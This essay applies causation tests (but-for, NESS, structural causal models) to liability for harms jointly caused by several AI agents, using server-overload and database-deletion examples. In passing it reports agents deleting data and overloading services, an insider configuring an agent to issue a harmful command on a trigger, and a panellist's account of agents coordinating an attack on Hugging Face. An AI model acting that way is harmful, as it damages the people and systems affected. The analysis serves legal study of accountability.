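# Overdetermined and jointly caused harms among multiple AI agents

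## How several AI agents can cause one harm

Several AI agents sometimes contribute to a single loss. The loss is overdetermined if their acts were more than enough to produce it, so that it would still have happened without one of them. It is jointly caused if every act was necessary. Lawyers have worked on such cases for about a century, mostly those involving people and natural events, and philosophers and computer scientists have more recently built formal theories of them. AI agents make these cases more important because they are numerous, often act alike, and can pass work to one another across companies. Anyone who wants to compensate a victim or punish a wrongdoer has to decide which agents caused the loss and what each should pay.

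An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world with little step-by-step human direction. Most agents now in use run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with added software that lets the model use tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as repeatedly planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only systems that could work with little oversight, pursue a broad objective through several steps, cope with loose instructions, and change their surroundings through tools. The last ability matters most for liability because an agent can delete a database itself, while bad advice from a chatbot usually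 does harm only when a person acts on it.

Each agent involves at least two roles: the developer builds the model, and the operator deploys an agent built on it. One company can fill both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent. But HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's business customers configure them. As a result, Staufer and colleagues point out, neither HubSpot nor the customer fully controls or sees the other's contribution. Legal experts quoted in The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* named the company that created an agent as the most obvious target of a lawsuit and the company that deployed it as another. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that two US senators announced on 1 October 2026, would expose both to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*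 (2026).

### Cause, fault and penalty

People often confuse three questions: whether an agent's act caused the harm, whether the act was wrongful, and what penalty should follow. Answering one does not settle the other two.

Negligence law separates cause from fault. In *Panel*, a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion of rogue agents, Keith (2026) writes that a claimant generally has to show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. A claimant who proves the first three can still lose by failing to prove the causal connection. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for investigating accidents among machines, makes the same separation in its verdicts, so it can report that an agent broke a rule but that the breach did not affect the outcome. For example, an agent might exceed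 its permitted request rate on a server that has already lost power.

An agent can also cause harm without being at fault. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient through a side effect that the doctor had no idea existed. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may deserve no blame. Du and Chen describe a case in which a hostile insider sets up an AI agent to issue a harmful command if a particular innocent agent has sent a message, and to behave well otherwise. The innocent agent's message then contributes to the harm. Du and Chen's system records that involvement but finds an agent culpable only if its own conduct also breached a duty.

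A penalty is any cost that someone imposes in response to a harm, including damages, fines and limits on an agent's resources or permissions. Different penalties require different kinds of fault. Criminal liability generally requires a particular state of mind, while a product liability claim can depend on a defect in the product. There is also some dispute about who should bear the penalty. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official on the panel that Keith covered, expressed the conventional view: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that holding humans liable will not always be enough, because agents make many decisions that no human reviews. They also want the law to allow an AI's own assets to be confiscated and its licences withdrawn.

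### Writing a case down as equations

Arguments about causation go better if the parties first agree on how the situation works. A structural causal model is a way of writing that down. It consists of variables, each standing for something that could have gone differently, and equations that fix how each variable responds when others change. Halpern's standard illustration is a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, let MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and let FF be 1 if the forest burns. If either lightning or a match is enough, then

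FF = max(L, MD)

The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, where the values on the right determine the value on the left, not the reverse. For example, if a volcano sets the forest alight, it doesn't follow that anyone dropped a match. To find out what would have happened if the arsonist had stayed at home, we set MD to 0, leave every other equation unchanged and recalculate. Halpern calls this an intervention. On a day with lightning, the result is max(1, 0) = 1, so the forest still burns.

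The equations in a model of this kind give the results of interventions. Identifying who caused the fire also requires a definition of causation, so two people who accept the same model can still disagree if they define causation differently.

They can also disagree about the model. Halpern divides the variables into those whose values come from outside the model, such as the dryness of the wood, and those that the equations determine. Only the second kind can be causes. If the model has no variable for unattended campfires, then no campfire can have caused the fire, whichever definition of causation is used. Similarly, if a server's owner never set a limit on incoming requests, the owner is a candidate cause alongside the AI agents only when the model includes a variable for that omission. Halpern thinks that many disputes about causation are really disputes about the model, and he counts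 it an advantage of the formalism that it makes them explicit.

### Three agents, a server and a database

Three firms each operate one agent. Agents A, B and C each send 100 requests a second to the same server, which has no other traffic. The server fails, costing its owner $90,000. Let A be 1 if agent A sends its requests and 0 if it does not. Define B and C the same way, and let F be 1 if the server fails and 0 if it does not. In the first three cases, all three agents send their requests, so the load is 300 requests a second and only the server's capacity varies.

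In the fourth case, agent A sends a command that deletes a database, and agent B's identical command arrives a moment later, when there is nothing left to delete. The variables A and B stand for each agent sending its command, HA is 1 if A's command deletes the database, HB is 1 if B's does, and D is 1 if the data are gone.

| Case | What it takes | Equation | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server fails at 100 requests a second | F = max(A, B, C) | Overdetermination: each agent suffices |
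| 2 | Server fails at 200 | F = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2, otherwise 0 | Overdetermination: any two suffice |
| 3 | Server fails at 300 | F = min(A, B, C) | Joint necessity |
| 4 | One delete command on an intact database | HA = A; HB = min(B, 1 − HA); D = max(HA, HB) | Preemption |

In case 1, the load is three times what the server can handle. In case 2, no agent could bring the server down alone, but it would still go down with one fewer agent. In case 3, the server goes down only if every agent contributes.

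The pattern depends on what the other agents did as well as on the equation. If C stays idle in case 2, the load drops to 200, and A and B both become necessary, although neither has changed its conduct. Similarly, Halpern contrasts a candidate who wins 11–0, with votes to spare, with one who wins 6–5 under the same majority rule and needs all six votes. A firm that runs one agent often won't know which of these situations its agent is in.

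In preemption, one act produces the harm before another act that would otherwise have produced it can take effect. In case 4, A's command goes through, so HA = 1, which makes HB = min(1, 0) = 0, and D = 1. The case is modeled on a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. A simpler model without HA and HB, D = max(A, B), is the equation of case 1 with two agents, and it treats A and B exactly alike. Halpern concludes that arguing for one cause over another in a case like this requires a model with a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the harm. In a shooting, that variable might be the side from which the bullet entered. With the database, it could be the reply that each command received, success for A and "not found" for B. That difference doesn't make B's conduct any better than A's, so the two may be equally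 at fault whatever one concludes about cause.

Real servers slow down before they fail, and real agents rarely send identical loads. Halpern notes that one could make the equations probabilistic, but the definitions would become much more complicated. The simple version is enough to show where the tests give different results.

### Why AI agents are likely to produce these patterns

The simplest reason several agents can cause one harm is that they may be copies of the same agent or run on the same model. An operator can run many instances of one agent, and Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can then repeat identically across all of them, unlike in a workforce of people who think for themselves. Agents at separate firms can also share a flaw, because firms tend to buy from the same few suppliers. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on GPT, Claude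 or Gemini models. If one of those models retries failed requests too aggressively, agents A, B and C may all do the same.

Using different suppliers may not help much either. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. The paper leaves open whether this holds outside finance. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) provides some related evidence from coordination games, in which language models made much more similar choices than people did, even with no reward for agreeing. People did far better than the models when the task was to choose differently from one another. Agents would need to do the same to stay off an overloaded server.

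Delegation tends to produce joint necessity. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes an agent built by one company that hands a task to a second company's agent, which in turn calls a third's. No human chose the combination, and the harm may come from the agents' interaction even if no single agent's output is obviously wrong. This argument is mostly about where the industry is heading, since it is unclear how common such delegation is now. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that deliberately connected agents were still rare, apart from coding tools that split a job among worker agents. Only six of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' survey supported Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents.

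Agents that have never exchanged a message can still converge on the same target, such as a server, road junction or public office. Agents that do communicate can also converge on a target. According to a panellist in Keith's report, OpenAI's agents shared information on a makeshift message board before they attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies a case very close to the server example, in which agents that cannot communicate decide repeatedly whether to draw one unit from a common resource, and the system overloads when total demand exceeds its capacity. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that the ratio of capacity to population determines whether more sophisticated agents help or hurt. When the resource was scarce, a greater diversity of models made overload worse, which suggests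 that diversity alone will not solve the problem.

Several agents can cause harm together even when nobody misbehaves. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) considers agents that help people find public services they are eligible for. Each request may be proper, but the surge in requests can still seriously strain the office that receives them.

### What a penalty needs from a causal finding

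A correct finding about what caused a harm is a good basis for a penalty only if it identifies the agents that contributed, establishes how much responsibility each bears, can be proved, and leads to better behaviour.

Reach matters because contributors could otherwise escape blame by recruiting more accomplices. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating incidents among agents, considers an adversary who spreads one act over many redundant agents. Suppressing any one of them barely changes the outcome, which might seem to clear each agent.

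A list of causes does not determine how much to charge each agent. The finding that A, B and C all caused the server to fail is consistent with charging each of them $30,000 or charging each of them $90,000, which would total three times the loss. Compensation has to add up to $90,000, but fines need not. Some methods assign each agent a number, but that number may not be a share of the total. Du and Chen, for example, state that their degrees of responsibility need not sum to one.

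Even in the toy example, causation is hard to prove. The three agents' own logs could be identical in cases 1, 2 and 3, because those cases differ only in the load at which the server fails, which is a property of the server. Case 4 depends on which of two commands arrived first. When agents delegate to one another, there may be no record of the handoffs.

The effect on behaviour depends on what agents and their operators expect. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur, so the method of attribution influences what they do. Arbel and colleagues add that sanctioning the wrong AI will not deter the one that did the harm. Likewise, if C's operator has to pay for a database that A deleted, A's operator has no reason to change anything.

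## Why the but-for test fails

Most inquiries into causation begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Some software that diagnoses failures among AI agents makes the same comparison. To apply the test, an investigator chooses an alternative to the act, reruns events with that alternative (an intervention, in a structural causal model), and compares the outcome with what actually happened. If the harm still occurs, the act did not cause it under the test.

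CALI's *Negligence*, a casebook chapter for law students, describes the case of Gary Garrison, who fell from a 14.5-foot wall at an Oregon rubbish station and sued the county, partly because it had put up no warning sign. But Garrison and his wife already knew about the drop and had discussed the need to be careful. The Oregon Supreme Court concluded in 2002 that no reasonable juror could think a sign would have made a difference, so that part of the claim failed.

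### What replaces the act

"Without the act" can mean two things, but it sounds as if it means only one, so the second step is easy to skip. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) distinguishes two versions of the test. One removes the activity altogether, and the other keeps the activity but supposes that the person took due care. Suppose due care requires a ten-foot wall around a cricket ground, the owner builds a nine-foot wall, and a ball flies over it more than ten feet up and causes an accident. Removing the cricket ground would have prevented the accident, but building a proper wall would not have.

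The difference can be large. In an example from the same paper, two firms pollute, and the monetary harm equals the square of their total emissions. Due care allows each firm 10 units. Firm A emits 15 and firm B emits 25, so the harm is 40² = 1600. If A had taken due care, the harm would have been 35² = 1225, which makes A the cause of 375. If A had not operated at all, the harm would have been 25² = 625, which makes A the cause of 975. The same calculations for B give 975 and 1375. When the replacement is no activity, the two firms' contributions add up to 2350, more than the 1600 that the victims lost.

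Lando and Schweizer report that scholars nearly all agree that courts replace the defendant's actual conduct with due care when they apply the test. What would have happened with due care can be hard to prove. In another of the casebook's examples, a pharmacy's instructions told a woman to take 1,600 milligrams of a drug a day, twice the maximum recommended dose, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The appeal court required evidence that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease, although very few people had ever taken so much. Lando and Schweizer think that a court without evidence about due care may fall back on the no-activity comparison or hold everyone liable for the whole loss.

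AI agents pose a further difficulty, because nobody has settled how a careful agent behaves. This matters little in the server cases. The equations compare 100 requests a second with none, but the verdicts would be the same if one agent were replaced with a careful agent that sent 50. The load would then be 250 requests a second, which is still enough to bring down the server in cases 1 and 2 but not in case 3.

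### The verdicts on the four cases

| Case | Rerun without agent A | But-for verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Server fails at 100 | F = max(0, 1, 1) = 1 | No agent is a cause |
| 2. Server fails at 200 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so F = 1 | No agent is a cause |
| 3. Server fails at 300 | F = min(0, 1, 1) = 0 | Each agent is a cause of the full $90,000 |
| 4. Two delete commands | HA = 0, HB = 1, D = 1 | Neither agent is a cause |

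In the first three cases the agents are interchangeable, so removing B or C gives the same result as removing A. Under the but-for test, then, none of the three agents in cases 1 and 2 caused the owner's $90,000 loss. A court could fix this in case 1 by adding a rule that an act is also a cause if it was sufficient by itself, and some courts have done so. That rule doesn't help in case 2, because no agent could have brought the server down alone. Lando and Schweizer give an old example with the same structure, in which three people push a car over a cliff and any two of them would have been enough.

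The verdict in case 3 is right about each agent, since the server would have survived if any one of them had been absent. But if a regulator fines every operator for the full harm, the fines total $270,000. A civil court can avoid this through joint liability, which lets the owner claim the whole $90,000 from whichever operator it chooses. That rule governs payment and doesn't change the causal finding.

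In case 4, A's command fails the but-for test because B's command would have deleted the database anyway. B's command fails it too, because A had already deleted everything. That seems right for B but clearly wrong for A, whose command did the damage. An operator could also exploit the test to protect a destructive agent from liability by running a second one just behind it. A's command did make the data disappear a moment sooner, but the owner is complaining about losing the data, and keeping it for another moment is worth almost nothing.

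Lando and Schweizer describe another pattern, in which one careless act blocks the effect of another. A doctor carelessly prescribes a drug that would kill the patient. A nurse carelessly fails to give it, and the patient gets worse but survives. If the doctor had prescribed the right drug, the nurse still wouldn't have given it. If the nurse had given the prescribed drug, the patient would have died. So neither is liable for the deterioration under the but-for test, even though the patient would have been fine if both had taken care.

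### Fires that merged

Judges dealt with overdetermined harm long before AI agents existed, including in cases about fires started by sparks from steam locomotives. In *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.* (1898), a jury blamed a railway for a fire that had merged with another of unknown origin before reaching the plaintiffs' property. Either fire alone would have destroyed the property. The trial judge ordered the railway to pay for the whole loss, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that the loss would have been the same without the railway's negligence, and that compensation is not a punishment for wrongdoing.

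The court would have decided differently if a negligent person had set the second fire. Each wrongdoer would then have been liable for the entire loss, partly because nobody could divide it and partly because each "in effect, adopts the conduct of his co-actor". The second reason is hard to take literally when the wrongdoers may never have heard of each other. Still, the railway's liability depended on how the other fire started.

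The Minnesota Supreme Court took another view in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.* (1920). Jacob Anderson claimed that a locomotive had set fire to a bog in August 1918, and that the fire had smouldered until October, when it flared up and burned his property. The railway blamed other fires sweeping through the region that day. The trial judge told the jury to hold the railway liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage. The Supreme Court approved this instruction and refused to adopt a rule that would excuse the railway just because the other fire was of unknown origin. Lawyers now treat *Anderson* as the standard authority for liability in such cases, but the opinion is less decisive than that suggests. The court relied partly on a Minnesota statute that made railways liable for fires without proof of negligence, and it doubted whether the evidence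 raised the question.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court then narrowed its own rule in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co* (1927). A railway's fire had met a fire of unknown origin and similar size 940 feet from the plaintiff's property, and the court made the railway pay for the entire loss. The court would excuse a defendant who proved that its fire had merged with one started by lightning, or with a much larger fire that engulfed it. Without this rule, two wrongdoers could each blame the other, and the property owner would get nothing.

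The dispute over whether an innocent second cause should defeat a claim has continued. Kohn explains in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* that the American Law Institute adopted *Anderson*'s approach in its Restatement, an influential summary of American law. During the pandemic, however, the Institute was debating whether to bar recovery when the other sufficient cause was innocent. Kohn opposed the change. She imagines a nursing home that negligently leaves its staff without protective equipment. A resident catches COVID-19 after exposure both to the staff and to another resident, whose brain injury prevents her from understanding the risk. If an innocent second cause defeated the claim, the home could escape liability by pointing to that resident.

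AI agents could raise the same question if, in a variation on case 1, agent A ignored a published request limit while ordinary customers happened to send enough traffic to bring the server down anyway. A's operator would owe nothing under *Cook* but might owe the full $90,000 under *Anderson*. The best argument for *Cook* is that the owner would have lost the money even if everyone had behaved properly, so compensation would leave the owner better off than good conduct would have. This seems strong when the facts are clear. When they aren't, *Kingston* offers a sensible compromise by making an operator prove any innocent traffic it relies on.

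### Why punishment may need a stricter test

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned a federal law that sets a minimum sentence of 20 years when death "results from" the use of a drug that the defendant distributed. Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge in which he also took several other drugs. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.

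The Supreme Court reversed. It read "results from" as requiring but-for causation, at least where the drug would not have been enough to kill by itself. No expert was prepared to say that the heroin alone would have killed Banka, so the Court didn't decide what should happen when each of several causes is sufficient. A law with the same wording would not apply to any AI agent in case 2, where no agent was necessary or sufficient, but it would apply to all three in case 3. Case 1 raises the question that the Court didn't decide.

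There are good reasons for a stricter causation test in punishment than in compensation. When a house burns down, somebody has to bear the loss, and under *Kingston* it falls on a wrongdoer. A longer prison sentence doesn't restore anything to the victim, so withholding it when causation is doubtful does less harm. Criminal guilt must also be proved beyond a reasonable doubt, and the Court asked how a jury could apply a contributing-cause rule to that standard if the drug made death 50 percent more likely, or 15, or five. Courts also resolve real ambiguity in criminal law in the defendant's favour, so that people can know in advance what the law punishes. And Burrage would still face a substantial sentence for selling heroin, because the causal finding decided only whether that sentence would be longer.

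The Court's appeal to ordinary language is less convincing. It observed that if a baseball team wins 1–0, the victory results from the batter's home run, but nobody would say that of an early home run in a 5–2 win. That may be so, but the team would still have won 4–2 without any one of its runs, so the but-for test implies that none of the five contributed to the victory. The Court was also interpreting only one statute, and it called the policy arguments beside the point. Congress could have written "contributes to" instead, and five states have adopted special rules for concurrent causes. A legislature that wants to punish the operators in case 2 can do either.

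### The same failure in a measure for moving agents

A more recent method gives degrees of causal responsibility in place of a yes or no, but it still changes one agent's act at a time. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, propose it for automated vehicles and mobile robots. They consider all the accelerations open to an agent and count as feasible those that avoid a collision. One agent's responsibility for another's path is then

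(V₀ − V) / V₀

where V is the size of the second agent's feasible set as things happened, and V₀ is its size if the first agent had made the normally expected move. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and limits scores to between −1 and 1.) For example, a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30 percent of the pedestrian's feasible actions scores 0.3.

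The expected move plays the same role as due care in the pollution example, and the choice of expected move again affects the score. An agent that moves aside to make room gets a negative score if agents are supposed to hold their course, but a score of zero if they are supposed to move aside.

In one simulated case, agent 2 stands still while agents 1 and 3 accelerate towards it from either side, leaving it no feasible actions. If agent 1 had stayed where it was, as expected, agent 3 would still have left agent 2 with no feasible actions, so V₀ and V are both zero and agent 1's score is zero. Agent 3 scores zero for the same reason. George and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers the actions of individuals, not the influence of groups, and they recommend measures of group responsibility for overdetermined cases.

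The scores can mislead even when the overlap is partial. Suppose agent 2 has ten equally large options, and agents 1 and 3 each rule out six, with five in common. Three options remain. If agent 1 had made the expected move, four would have remained, so its score is (4 − 3)/4 = 0.25. If it had been the only agent obstructing agent 2, it would have scored (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. Each agent appears less responsible as the overlap between the options they rule out grows.

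### What the test gets right

The but-for test is still a good place to start. It requires only one comparison, and a jury can understand it. When one agent deletes a database and nothing else threatened the data, the test gives the right answer. It also works when an act causes harm only in combination with other conditions, as long as the act was necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court gives the example of poisoning a man already weakened by several diseases. The poison is a cause if he would have lived without it. Failing to hold anyone liable doesn't necessarily make people careless, either. According to Lando and Schweizer, Shavell showed in 1980 that taking care can still be each party's best choice if it expects the others to do so.

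One can also apply the test to a group. Removing all three agents in case 1 or case 2 keeps the server up, so together they caused the failure. *Burrage* discusses a proposal of this kind from a leading treatise on tort law, under which each person's conduct counts as a cause if the group's combined conduct is a but-for cause and testing the members one at a time would absolve them all. The Court noted that no judicial opinion had approved that formulation by 1984, and it declined to adopt the government's similar rule for the drug statute. The idea is more attractive for compensation. Lando and Schweizer note that courts sometimes hold two parties jointly liable because the loss would not have occurred if neither had been negligent.

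The difficulty is deciding who belongs in the group. If we add a fourth agent that sent the server nothing, it is still true that the server would have stayed up without the four of them. The treatise's rule covers only people whose conduct is suitably related to the event, but it does not specify what that relation has to be. In case 4, removing both A and B saves the database, so the group test treats them alike, even though B's command had nothing left to delete.

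## The NESS test

The group version of the but-for test left open which agents belong in the group. The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", supplies a rule. Under this test, an act is a cause of a harm if some set of conditions that actually existed was sufficient for the harm and would not have been sufficient without the act. The act need not have been necessary for the harm itself, so it can still be a cause even if other agents were doing the same damage at the same time.

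### From Hart and Honoré to Wright

The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea behind the NESS test in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They started from David Hume's view that nobody observes a causal force directly. When we say that a dropped match caused a fire, we rely on a general law, learned from experience, listing conditions that are together enough for a fire, such as a flame, dry wood and oxygen. John Stuart Mill added that several different sets of conditions can each be enough, even on one occasion. The list must leave out anything irrelevant. Otherwise, as Wright notes in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), a pink ribbon in the hair of the person who started the fire could count as a cause if someone added it to a set that was already sufficient.

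Wright says that Hart and Honoré assumed a cause had to be either necessary for the harm or sufficient for it independently of any competing cause. That requirement covers cases 1 and 3 but not case 2, where no agent was necessary and none could bring the server down alone. They also refused to apply the test to someone who only gave another person an opportunity to act. Under that restriction, if agent A leaves a password in a shared file and agent B uses it to delete records, A would not count as a cause.

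Wright, an American law professor, dropped these restrictions in a 1985 article and argued that the test then covered every kind of case. In 1988 he distinguished several senses of "necessary" and "sufficient". In the 2001 article he made the wording more exact by requiring the act to be necessary for the set's sufficiency, not just a necessary element of a sufficient set. He made this change to answer technical objections from Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress, colleagues at the University of Iowa, and he admits that most readers won't see any difference.

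*Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904) shows why the restrictions had to be dropped. In that case, 26 mill owners discharged sewage into a creek in New York. Each owner's share was "merely nominal", but the combined stench made the land downstream useless. The court held all the owners responsible. Wright supposes that N discharges were enough for the injury, where N is well above one and below 26. Each discharge was then necessary for the sufficiency of a set made up of itself and N − 1 others. The remaining discharges made the stench worse and did not stop that set from having its effect.

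### The test as a procedure

To apply the test to an agent, an investigator lists the conditions that existed, picks a subset that includes the agent's act and was sufficient for the harm, and checks whether the subset would still be sufficient without the act. If it wouldn't, the act is a cause. If it would, the investigator has to try another subset, and can clear the agent only if the act isn't necessary for the sufficiency of any subset.

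The choice of subset matters in Case 2, in which the server fails at 200 requests a second. If the investigator picks all three agents' requests, removing A's still leaves 200 a second from B and C, which is enough to cause the failure, so this subset doesn't show that A was a cause. But the requests of A and B alone are also sufficient, and removing A's from that pair leaves only 100 a second, which is too few, so A was a cause under the NESS test.

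| Case | A sufficient set that includes A's act | What is left without A's act | NESS verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Server fails at 100 | A's requests | No load | A, B and C are each a cause |
| 2. Server fails at 200 | A's and B's requests | A load of 100 | A, B and C are each a cause |
| 3. Server fails at 300 | All three agents' requests | A load of 200 | A, B and C are each a cause |
| 4. Two delete commands | A's command and an intact database | An intact database and no command | A is a cause; B is not |

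In case 3 only one set of requests is sufficient, so the NESS test gives the same result as the but-for test. As long as the outcome isn't partly random, anything that passes the but-for test also passes the NESS test, but not the other way round.

B's command does not count as a cause in case 4 because it could delete the data only if they still existed when it arrived, and they didn't. Wright makes the same point about a fire that reaches a house after another fire has burned it down. The general law about fires destroying houses requires the house to be still standing when the fire arrives, and it wasn't when the later fire did.

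The owner may not know at what load the server fails, and that uncertainty would defeat a claim under the but-for test. Under the NESS test, all three agents are causes in each of the first three cases, so the owner doesn't need to prove the exact load. Wright observes that the court in *Anderson*, the Minnesota case about merged fires, likewise didn't require proof that the railway's fire was either necessary for the damage or sufficient by itself.

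### Section 27 of the Restatement

The second edition of the American Law Institute's Restatement, from 1965, already supplemented the but-for test with a rule for forces that were each sufficient to cause the harm. The rule covered only "actively operating" forces, and Wright illustrates what this excludes with a chain that can hold 200 pounds. Bob lets a link rust until it can hold only 150, and Carol then hangs 220 pounds on the chain. It would have broken under Carol's load without the rust, and it would have broken at the rusty link without the last 20 pounds. The rule required both forces to be active, and rust isn't, so under the Restatement neither Bob's neglect nor Carol's excess load was a cause. Something similar could happen if a careless owner reduced a server's capacity and an agent then sent more requests than even a well-maintained server could handle.

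Wright wrote the 2001 article for a conference on the third edition. He doubted that jurors, or even law professors, could apply the NESS test with full rigour, so he proposed a simpler text. A court would first apply the but-for test and stop if the act passed. Otherwise, it would ask whether the act was sufficient independently of competing causes, or was "a causally relevant part, no matter how minimal" of a completed account of how the injury happened.

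The American Law Institute chose a narrower rule in section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts. If several acts occur, and each alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, section 27 treats each as a cause. This covers case 1, but the section's text doesn't cover case 2. Comment f, an official explanation printed with the section, extends the rule to people whose conduct was sufficient only in combination. In its version of the car example, three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain road, and all three are causes. The same reasoning applies to the three agents in case 2.

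A Restatement isn't legislation, so courts can reject it. In *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton* (2023), Wright says that courts increasingly use the NESS test, including the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. But Wright is not a neutral observer, and in *Burrage* the U.S. Supreme Court required but-for causation for a drug that would not have killed by itself.

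### What "sufficient" means

The verdict on B in case 4 depends on the meaning of "sufficient", which the test doesn't define. Halpern illustrates the problem with a story Wright also discussed. Claire poisons Pamela's tea. Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together look sufficient for Pamela's death, and the drinking alone is not. So the poisoning seems to pass the test, although the shot killed her.

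Wright answers that the set needs a further condition, that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, and that this condition never held. Halpern replies that adding it makes the set no more sufficient, because the poison kills Pamela unless she is already dead. The same reasoning would make B a cause of the lost data. Once B has sent its command, the data will be gone whatever A does, because B's command will delete them unless A's already has. Halpern also asks where the list of conditions should stop, since it could also require that Pamela wasn't immune to the poison and that nobody gave her an antidote.

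Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, make a similar objection using two collapsed bridges. The first blocks a ship's route to port. The second, further up the river, would have blocked it too, but the ship never got that far. Wright says the second collapse wasn't a cause of the delay. Fumerton and Kress point out that the second collapse and the ship's position downstream of it, with no other route available, still guarantee that the ship won't arrive, even if it never reaches the second bridge.

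Wright replies that a guarantee of this kind isn't enough, because he requires causal sufficiency. Every condition in the relevant causal law, including the result, must actually have occurred on that occasion. A causal law also runs in one direction, from cause to effect. A falling barometer may let us predict a storm, but it doesn't help produce one. B's command fits the law about delete commands only if it found data to delete. It found none, so B is not a cause.

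Fumerton and Kress think that this rescues the verdict but makes the definition circular, because Wright now defines causation in terms of causal laws. They doubt that anyone has distinguished causal laws from other laws of nature without relying on the idea of a cause. The objection is a good one if the aim is to explain what causation is, but it matters less to a court or regulator deciding who deleted a database. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, points out that Judea Pearl, who developed structural causal models, reads each equation in them as a law that determines one variable from others. People who agree on the equations therefore agree on the causal laws, and the list of conditions includes only the variables in the model. The verdict on B then depends on how good the model is. If someone writes case 4 as D = max(A, B), with no variable for which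 command did the deleting, B becomes a cause again.

Some critics, including the legal philosopher Michael Moore, reject the reliance on general laws altogether. Wright (2024), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, accuses Moore of relying too much on his own intuitions.

Randomness creates a more practical difficulty. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb triggered by the decay of a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years. It happens to go off after five minutes and destroys a house. No set of prior conditions was sufficient for the explosion, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test, although it passes the but-for test. If someone else had planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later, planting the first bomb fails both tests. Real servers may be a bit like this, because the same load can crash a server one time and only slow it another time. One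 could treat the unknown details of the server's state as a fixed background condition, but that assumes some such details determine whether it crashes. Puppe and Wright (2016) report that when causation is generally impossible to prove, some courts presume it or make defendants pay in proportion to its statistical probability.

### A thousand agents

Suppose that 1,000 agents each send 100 requests a second to a server that fails at 1,000 requests a second. Ten agents would have been enough to bring it down, so the total load is a hundred times what was needed. Any agent together with nine others is sufficient for the failure, but without that agent the group sends only 900 requests a second. All 1,000 agents are therefore causes under the NESS test. Each belongs to more than 10²¹ such groups of ten, yet 991 agents would have had to send no requests to prevent the failure.

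Counting every agent as a cause is better than the alternatives, though it may seem wrong to blame an agent for so small a part of such a large excess. If no agent is a cause, the but-for problem returns. If only ten are, we have no basis for choosing which ten, because the agents did the same thing at the same time.

The objection is stronger when contributions are unequal. If a customer also sends one request a second, nine agents and the customer produce a load of only 901, while ten agents make the server fail without the customer. The customer is therefore not necessary in any sufficient set if each agent's load must be counted in full. But Wright allows a set to include the fact that someone contributed "at least" a certain amount. The tenth agent sent 100 requests a second, so a set can include the fact that it sent at least 99. Together with nine full loads and the customer's one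 request, that guarantees a load of 1,000. Without the customer, the load could be only 999, so the test counts the customer as a cause of the failure.

Halpern discusses the same device in Wright's pollution example. One defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, when 14 are enough for the injury. The first discharge would have caused the injury alone. Wright would still count the second as a cause, because 13 units together with at least one unit from the first defendant are sufficient. Halpern's answer depends on what the first defendant could have done. If it could only discharge nothing or all 15 units, the second discharge isn't a cause. If it could also have discharged four, the second discharge is a cause. Agent B's status as a cause would then depend on whether agent A had a speed control or only an on-off switch. That seems a strange basis for penalising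 B, which had no influence over A's design. Wright's approach avoids that result, but only by also counting the customer as a cause.

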